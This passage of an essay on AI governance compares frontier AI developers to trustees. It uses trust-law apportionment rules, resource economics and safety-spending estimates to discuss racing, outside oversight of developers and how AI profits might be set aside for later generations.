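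Suppose two rivals each have a 3 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe over the next ten years. If the steward stays out, the total risk is 1 − 0.97², or about 5.9 per cent. If it competes, it adds a 1 per cent risk, but its safety research lowers each rival's risk to 2.4 per cent. The total is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.976², or about 5.7 per cent, so competing helps a little. But if the extra competition makes the rivals hurry and raises each one's risk by a tenth, to 2.64 per cent, the total is about 6.2 per cent and the steward should have stayed out. The steward's own risk is only a third of each rival's original risk, yet it has to cut each rival's risk by about a sixth to offset the risk it adds.

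The first premise has the most support. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, so they have no motive to excuse the race. They conclude that a halt has to be global, not that careful developers should keep competing.

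Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung dispute the fourth premise in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). They argue that trying to be first encourages everyone to cut corners on safety, and that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If so, the United States could create the rival that Americans fear by racing. But their evidence is about governments, and companies in one country may already be racing each other whatever China does.

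Anthropic's conduct bears on the first two premises. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules, took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy instead relies on published plans and risk reports. Parliament made a similar change for English trustees when it replaced their duty to sell with a duty to review.

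The change fits the first premise, since a pause by one company achieves less if others carry on. But it weakens the second, because a steward is supposed to be worth having in the race for being more careful, and competition led a developer with that reputation to relax one of its promises. Anthropic still paused some of its training in the summer, after it had given up the promise to do so.

The new rule would also work badly if every developer adopted it. In a close race, no developer has a significant lead, so none would pause, even though that is when they are most tempted to take risks.

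### How coordination changes the argument

A trustee who says that the neighbour would take the firework maker anyway should at least have spoken to the neighbour. The rivals may be continuing only because they expect the steward to continue, in which case their behaviour is not fixed, contrary to the first premise. If the three developers in the example all waited until each had reduced its own risk to 0.5 per cent, the total would be about 1.5 per cent. None can achieve this alone, but each could promise to wait if the others did. A developer would lose little by promising this if the others refused.

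Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something of this kind on 12 September 2026 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the pace of development, and for governments to cooperate globally. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing and pledged to match that commitment, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right".

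Altman's pledge is some evidence for the third premise, since a rival copied a safety measure within days. But admitting evaluators is easier than slowing down, because a company can do it without changing its pace. The second proposal, on pace, needs several companies to act together, and praise for the essay did not commit anyone to that. According to ETV Bharat (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Axios reported that the American and Chinese governments agreed in September to open a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks, but neither step limits what anyone may build.

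Scher and colleagues describe a possible binding limit. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs using more than 10²⁴ computing operations and monitored those using more than 10²². Inspectors would locate the specialised chips that training requires, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. With these checks, a developer would not have to take a rival's word that it had stopped.

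The limit is very strict. By the proposal's figures, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model available in 2025, took about four times as much computing as the ban would allow. People could go on using existing systems, so the living would keep their present income from AI but give up most of its growth, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues accept this loss. They also concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist and that better training methods could make the limits less effective.

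Until there is an agreement, a steward can still argue that its rivals leave it no choice, but only as a reason for continuing for now. If it refuses to join a workable agreement once one is available, it can no longer make that argument.

### The trustee who is also the life tenant

Suppose the husband appoints his widow as trustee of the shop lease, with a power to postpone the sale for her own benefit. In the first year, she receives about £3,240 if she sells the lease and £10,000 if she keeps it. She may have good reasons for keeping it, but her children would want to know what they are.

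A developer that both decides on a release and earns the revenue from it has a similar reason to delay a conversion. The riskier a profitable system is, the more the developer stands to gain from the decision.

The argument from competition makes this conflict harder to manage because it gives a developer an unselfish reason to reach the profitable conclusion, and because it depends on the developer's opinion of its own carefulness. Every frontier company can say it is more careful than the others, but they cannot all be right. Scher and colleagues note that Musk has indicated he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen without him. If several developers reason this way, each can treat the race as caused by others while adding to it.

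When a steward has a conflict of interest, someone without a share of the revenue should judge the second and fourth premises. The conflict does not make the argument wrong, since a widow who keeps the lease may have noticed that nobody will pay a fair price for it this year. In *Janes*, the bank was both an executor and the sole trustee, and Denman observed that it seemed to think that, as executor, it had to account only to itself as trustee. A developer whose own staff write the safety case, approve it and review the results is accountable to itself in much the same way.

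### Who can compel a decision?

Several outsiders can examine a developer's decisions, but few can change them. The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Check | What it can do | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators working inside a company | Find faults and report them | No, the company decides what to do about them |
| Outside auditor under the White House accord | Examine the company's internal controls | No, the accord is voluntary |
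| New York's RAISE Act | Impose legal duties on frontier developers | Not yet, as it takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California's Attorney General | Take OpenAI to court over its 2025 agreement | Possibly, if a court finds a breach and orders it |

Evaluators inside a company can see problems that outsiders would miss, such as the flaws that METR and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's internal systems. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can limit what they see or stop inviting them.

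The White House accord, which Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board. The Associated Press headline, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), describes it fairly. A signatory that ignored its auditor might be embarrassed, but nobody could sue it for breaking the accord.

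A company would find it harder to ignore an auditor required by state law, since it could not dismiss the audit when it disliked the findings. But the power to inspect a system does not include the power to forbid its release, which a state would have to grant expressly. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives January 2027 as the start date for New York's law, so any duties it imposes came too late for release decisions in 2026.

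An attorney general can ask a court to compel a steward to act. In *Janes*, New York's Attorney General filed objections on behalf of the charities, which the bank had never contacted. Later generations also need someone to act for them without being asked. But the Attorney General acted after most of the money had been lost, and the case lasted until 1997. A court would have to act before a dangerous AI system was released, when the evidence of danger may be incomplete.

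California's agreement with OpenAI does not distinguish between people alive now and later generations. The Attorney General could therefore more easily show that directors had put profit ahead of safety than that they had released a system too soon because they wanted to help today's patients. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release without going to court, but it is part of the organisation whose decision it is checking.

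The rule in *Mayo* suggests a way to give evaluators real power without a new statute. A developer could bind itself by contract to release its most hazardous systems only if an independent evaluator agreed. The evaluator would need secure funding and a right to see the evidence. She would also have to give reasons for a refusal and set a date to review it, because someone who earns nothing from a release, and takes the blame if it goes wrong, may be too ready to delay benefits to people alive now.

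## How should the benefits be shared while the risky asset is kept?

A trustee who has not yet sold the shop lease still collects the rent. If he pays all of it to the widow, she spends part of the children's capital every year. English judges prevented this by apportionment, the division of a receipt between income and capital. A steward who keeps a risky AI system in use faces a similar decision about how to divide the money it earns.

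### The 4 per cent rule

Until the trustee sold the asset, the life tenant was entitled only to a fair yield, roughly the income she would have received if the trustee had already sold it and bought authorised investments. According to the Law Commission, nineteenth-century judges varied the rate, but every reported decision from 1920 onwards used 4 per cent.

A smaller version of the shop lease pays £100 at the end of each of ten years and then nothing. At 4 per cent it is worth £811.09, so the widow may have £32.44 of the first £100. Under *Re Fawcett*, the 1940 case about making up a shortfall in her income, the trustee adds the other £67.56 to the capital and buys authorised investments with it. The widow takes the income from those investments.

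The trustee assessed all the unauthorised assets together, so a good year for one could make up for a bad year for another. But once he had added a surplus to capital, he could not take it back to help the widow later, even if the lease paid £100 one year and £10 the next.

Judges last considered the rate in 1961, and by 2004 the Law Commission thought a fixed figure based on old government stock was out of date. The sums at stake were usually too small to justify asking a court for a new rate. But the rate makes a large difference. British government stock paid around 15 per cent at times in the mid-1970s, though much of that only made up for inflation. At 15 per cent the lease is worth £501.88 and a fair yield is £75.28. At 1 per cent the figures are £947.13 and £9.47. An award of £32.44 would give the widow less than half her fair share at 15 per cent and more than three times her fair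 share at 1 per cent.

American courts had a more flexible formula. In *Estate of Bothwell*, which concerned the late sale of a Colorado ranch, the California judge Shinn applied a Restatement passage that uses "the current rate of return on trust investments". That rate was 4 per cent in this case.

### Sell the asset or replace it

In England, apportionment applied only until the trustee sold the asset, but the American Restatement of 1935 made it an alternative to selling. A trustee with a wasting asset had to sell it or "make provision for amortization", which means setting aside enough of the receipts to replace the asset's value by the time the asset runs out. He could therefore keep the lease for all ten years if he built up the reserve.

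Courts were reluctant to enforce this rule. In *Reserves Against the Depreciation of Real Property Held by a Trustee* (1951), Capron found that judges accepted quite slight evidence that the testator wanted the life tenant to have everything. It could be enough that the wasting property was a small part of the fund, or that the testator had treated its receipts as income. Judges doubted that testators had the rule in mind when they made their wills.

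They also didn't treat buildings as wasting assets, although a building can become obsolete even if its owner maintains it well. In 1949 a New York judge ordered trustees to build a reserve from the rents of several apartment houses, which depreciated by more than $20,000 a year. Capron thought the earlier New York cases supported the opposite view.

Legislators preferred fixed percentages. Under a model statute of 1962, the life tenant received up to 5 per cent of the asset's original value each year, and the rest counted as capital. The drafters dropped this rule in the statute's 1997 successor, and a bill in the Maine Legislature to adopt that successor reprints their reasons. If royalties from a patent rose, the remainderman got all of the increase. If they fell sharply, the life tenant took most of what was left. Even a steady asset usually left less capital than it had been worth at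 the start. On the ten-year lease, for example, the widow would take £40.55 a year and the children would end up with £594.46.

The 1997 statute instead gives 10 per cent of each receipt to income and 90 per cent to capital, so both beneficiaries share any rise or fall. The trustee doesn't have to value the asset or choose an interest rate.

Newer statutes again base income's share on the asset's value where it can be determined. Utah Code's *Receipts normally apportioned* (2024) allocates receipts to income up to 3 per cent of that value, and applies the 10 per cent rule only if the trustee cannot determine the value. The California Probate Code uses 4 per cent, with the same fallback.

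### How much capital is left after ten years

The table compares four ways of dividing the £100 payments, assuming that the widow lives for more than ten years and the trustee can always invest at 4 per cent. He pays the interest on the reserve to the widow in the second and fourth rows, and adds it to the reserve in the third.

| Method | Widow's income in year 1 | Widow's income in year 10 | Her income each year afterwards | Capital after ten years |
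|---|---|---|---|---|
| No apportionment | £100 | £100 | Nothing | Nothing |
| English rule, original valuation kept | £32.44 | £56.76 | £27.02 | £675.56 |
| Reserve of £67.56 a year | £32.44 | £32.44 | £32.44 | £811.09 |
| 10/90 rule | £10 | £42.40 | £36 | £900 |

The English rule leaves the children £135.53 short because it pays the widow twice on some of the capital. After the first year, the lease has nine payments left and is worth £743.53. The other £67.56 of its original value is in authorised investments. A 4 per cent return on the two together is £32.44. The widow gets that amount, because the rule still pays her 4 per cent of the original £811.09, but she also gets the £2.70 earned by the new investments. This overpayment grows every year and reaches £24.32 in the tenth.

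The trustee could correct this by revaluing the lease each year. The widow's share of the rent would then fall as her income from the investments rose, so she would receive £32.44 every year and the children would get the full £811.09. *Fla. Stat. 738.410* does something similar by reducing the asset's recorded value whenever money goes to capital. But it allocates 5 per cent of that value to income, so if investments earn only 4 per cent, the children end up with about £748.

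The 10/90 rule errs the other way. If the widow takes the interest on the reserve, the trustee needs to save only £81.11 a year to preserve the original value, but the rule requires him to save £90. This reduces her income mainly in the early years. If she dies after two years, she will have received £23.60, compared with £64.88 under the reserve method. Saving 90 per cent is about right for a lease with four or five years to run, but 58 per cent would be enough for a thirty-year lease.

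### Oil, forests and saving for later generations

The 1997 statute also covers natural resources, and treats them differently depending on whether they are renewable. The life tenant receives the proceeds of timber sold no faster than the forest grows, and the proceeds of any timber sold beyond that are capital. Receipts from renewable water are income, but 90 per cent of the receipts from water that will run out are capital. For oil, the drafters wanted the trustee to buy other assets that would still produce income when the wells were empty.

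Economists reached a similar rule for whole countries. In 1977 John Hartwick showed that a society using up a resource can keep its consumption constant if it invests all the rent from the resource (its value beyond the cost of extracting it) in machines, buildings and other produced capital.

The proof is short if extraction costs nothing. Let K be produced capital, R the amount of the resource used each year, and F(K, R) total output. F_K and F_R are what one more unit of each adds to output, and a prime marks a rate of change over time. People consume whatever they don't invest, so C = F − K′. If they invest exactly the rent, K′ = F_R × R, and consumption changes at the rate

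C′ = F_R × R × (F_K − F_R′/F_R).

The first term in the bracket is the return on produced capital, and the second is the rate at which the resource's price rises. Owners can sell the resource now and invest the money, or leave it in the ground and sell it later. In a competitive market both choices must earn the same return, so the bracket is zero and consumption stays constant.

The result assumes a constant population and no technical progress. It also assumes that produced capital can substitute well enough for the resource as the resource runs down, which is plausible for oil but not for drinking water.

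Hartwick's society lives on the rest of its output while it invests the rent. A country with little besides its oil has to spend some of the rent, and Salah El Serafy, an economist at the World Bank, worked out in 1989 how much it could spend. If the oil brings in R at the end of each of the next n years and savings earn interest at a rate r, the amount it can spend for ever is

X = R × (1 − 1/(1 + r)^n).

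At 4 per cent interest, a country with ten years of oil left can spend 32.44 per cent of its receipts, the same share the widow gets in the first year. If the oil will last fifty years, the country can spend about 86 per cent. As the oil runs down, it has to recalculate and save a larger part of each payment, while interest on its savings makes up for the smaller part it can spend.

Norway's rule is stricter. The state pays its net revenue from oil and gas into a fund that was worth about 20 trillion kroner in 2025. Since 2001, governments have aimed to spend, on average over time, no more than the fund's expected return after inflation. They first estimated that return at 4 per cent and lowered the estimate to 3 in 2017, whereas the English courts never revised their own 4 per cent figure.

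### Putting AI money aside

A developer can apportion its revenue, but it can't apportion most of what people gain from AI, because those gains go straight to users rather than into a fund. For example, a hospital that uses AI to diagnose a patient can't set aside part of the diagnosis for her descendants.

A steward also cannot calculate 4 per cent of the value of humanity's survival. Under the American fallback for an asset that nobody can value, nine-tenths of the receipts would count as capital. For some oil interests, though, the 1997 rule applies only to what is left after expenses. If the same were true here, a developer that spent all its revenue on new chips would set nothing aside, however much risk it was taking.

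The best-known early plan for setting AI profits aside was the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed in 2020. An AI company would promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits, for example those above 1 per cent of the world's output, which is now more than $1 trillion a year. Such a promise costs little while the profits are unlikely, so companies might be willing to make it early. But the money would arrive only after the company had deployed very powerful systems, by which time it may be too late to make them safe.

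OpenAI announced in October 2025 that its Foundation would initially commit $25 billion to health and to protecting society from AI risks. The Foundation plans to give away $1 billion in 2026, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, an online list of donors and their budgets. That is about 0.6 per cent of the $167 billion its interests in OpenAI were worth at the end of 2025. A 4 per cent yield would be $6.7 billion. Like the oil shares in *Re Smith*, the stake may grow a lot while paying present beneficiaries very little.

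A stake in OpenAI is also a poor reserve against the dangers of AI, because it is likely to lose its value when people most need it. The trustee of the hundred houses would make the same mistake if he saved for fire damage by buying shares in the firework business.

Public wealth funds, which several people proposed for AI in 2026, would have the same weakness if they held mainly AI shares. They could spread the profits much more widely than the companies do, but a government that paid its citizens from those profits would have a reason to favour fast deployment. Later generations would benefit only if the government kept enough of the return in the fund to maintain its real value.

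Under the 1997 statute, a trustee who is also a beneficiary may not use the power to move money between income and capital, but a co-trustee who is not a beneficiary may. By analogy, neither a developer nor a government about to face an election should decide alone how the benefits are shared.

### Which losses can money repair?

A well-run fund could make up for much of the gradual depletion discussed earlier, such as lost skills. In the earlier example, a profession that took in too few beginners was 2,000 people short. If training each replacement costs £100,000, the profession needs £200 million. It could have that in twenty years by investing about £91 million now at 4 per cent after inflation. The fund would work because 38,000 members would still be there to teach the replacements.

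Even for losses of this kind, saving is harder for the world than for one country. Norway can buy shares abroad and later use the income to import what it needs, but humanity has nobody else to trade with. Money in a bank account is a claim on other people's work, and it is worth nothing if nobody is left to do that work. A world fund would therefore help later people only if it paid for things that last, such as laboratories, trained teachers or published research.

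For that reason, no fund can compensate anyone for extinction. In an earlier example, a release gave people alive now a benefit of 10 and carried a 5 per cent chance of a loss of 100 for later people. Suppose the steward sets aside 5.3 for later people, who receive it only if the catastrophe does not happen. Their expected payment is 0.95 × 5.3, or about 5, which equals their expected loss, but all the money goes to people who suffered no loss.

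Lenders accept a similar arrangement when they charge risky borrowers a higher rate. It works for a bank because the interest from a hundred sound loans covers the losses on the few that fail. Humanity can't spread the risk to its survival over many worlds, and later generations have not agreed to the terms.

In *Estate of Bothwell*, the trustee argued that the remaindermen needed more protection than the life beneficiaries, who were the dead man's adopted daughters. He said that lost capital "can never be replenished", whereas a trust that earns no income for a time loses only that income. Shinn was not persuaded, because the trustee had a clear duty to sell and the life beneficiaries should have had the income. Money could have made up for either loss in that case. The trustee's argument is much stronger when the capital is humanity's survival, and it also applies to a permanent loss of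 control, because whoever held power could take the fund.

### Spending on safety

If the trustee keeps the firework maker as a tenant, he would do better to spend part of the rent on a stone store for the powder than to bank it all. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, estimates how much a society that is going to develop AI anyway should spend on reducing the risk.

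He starts from the value of roughly $10 million that American agencies place on a life when they write safety rules. At that value, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the annual GDP per head of about $85,000. He also points out that Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

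In Jones's main case, there is a single 1 per cent risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which reduces the risk to 0.67 per cent. Jones then varied the assumptions in 10 million simulations. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of them. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. These results count only people alive now. Giving some weight to future people raises the average to 18.4 per cent.

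These percentages seem too high on the paper's own figures. In the main case, spending a year's GDP reduces the risk by 0.25 percentage points. That reduction is worth $25,000 to each person but costs each person $85,000, so people who cared only about themselves would refuse. The optimal spending in the model is even higher than this, apparently because the model counts the lost consumption only once, although people would give it up in each of the ten years.

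Correcting this makes the answer depend much more on the size of the risk. With Jones's other assumptions unchanged, the first dollars spent on safety are worthwhile for present people only if the risk is above about 2.5 per cent. In the survey of AI researchers that he cites, the median estimate was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. At the steward's earlier estimate of 7.6 per cent, spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk by 1.9 percentage points. That reduction would be worth $190,000 to each person, so heavy spending would again be justified. Jones's modest allowance for future people triples the value of avoiding extinction, which lowers the threshold to about 0.8 per cent. A steward who has to protect later generations should therefore pay for safety in some cases where living people, considering only themselves, would not.

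Nobody knows how much risk a given sum would remove. Jones's paper also has a quick estimate of 1.8 per cent of GDP, which assumes a 1 per cent risk. In slides from July 2025, Jones gets the same figure from a risk one-tenth as large by assuming that spending is ten times as effective. Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, praised the paper's boldness but noted the "huge uncertainty" about its inputs.

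*The Economics of p(doom)* finds that even on low estimates of the risk, a planner would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid it. That figure is for complete safety, which nobody can offer, so it is an upper limit on useful spending.

Actual spending is far lower than any of these figures. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a syndicated New York Times column from 2025, puts 1 per cent of American GDP at about $300 billion and cites an estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI the year before. Donations have grown quickly since then. The budgets in the *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, including an expected $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. These totals are rough and may count some money twice.

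The comparison is a little unfair because the bulletin covers only donors. Developers also pay for safety, including the extra computing OpenAI now uses to monitor its models. Most of the 4 per cent in the Covid comparison was lost economic activity rather than direct spending. By that measure, the profit a developer forgoes when it delays a release to make it safer also counts as safety spending. Even so, $1.8 billion is only 0.6 per cent of $300 billion. If the risk is anywhere near the researchers' median estimate, the world is probably spending too little.

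Suddenly raising spending to $300 billion a year would probably waste a lot of money, because few people are trained to do the work. Some of the research might also make AI more powerful without making it safer. A steward could start with protection that has a known use, such as fixing the software flaws that AI systems find, and spend more as the evidence improves. The OpenAI Foundation could pay for some of this by selling shares, which would convert part of its stake in a hazardous business into protection against the hazard.

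Trust law has a rule about who should bear such costs. The Law Commission reports that in *Carver v Duncan* (1985) the House of Lords treated premiums for insurance that protected a trust fund's value as a cost to capital. The widow and children then share the cost, because she loses the income on the money spent and they inherit a smaller fund. A government that borrows to pay for AI safety divides the cost in much the same way, because later taxpayers repay some of the debt. That seems fair if the spending works, since later taxpayers have the most to gain from it.

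Jones's slides also raise the possibility of taxing the chips that AI developers use and spending the revenue on safety research. Developers would pay more as they used more computing power, whether or not they had made a profit, so the money would start to come in before the most dangerous systems existed.
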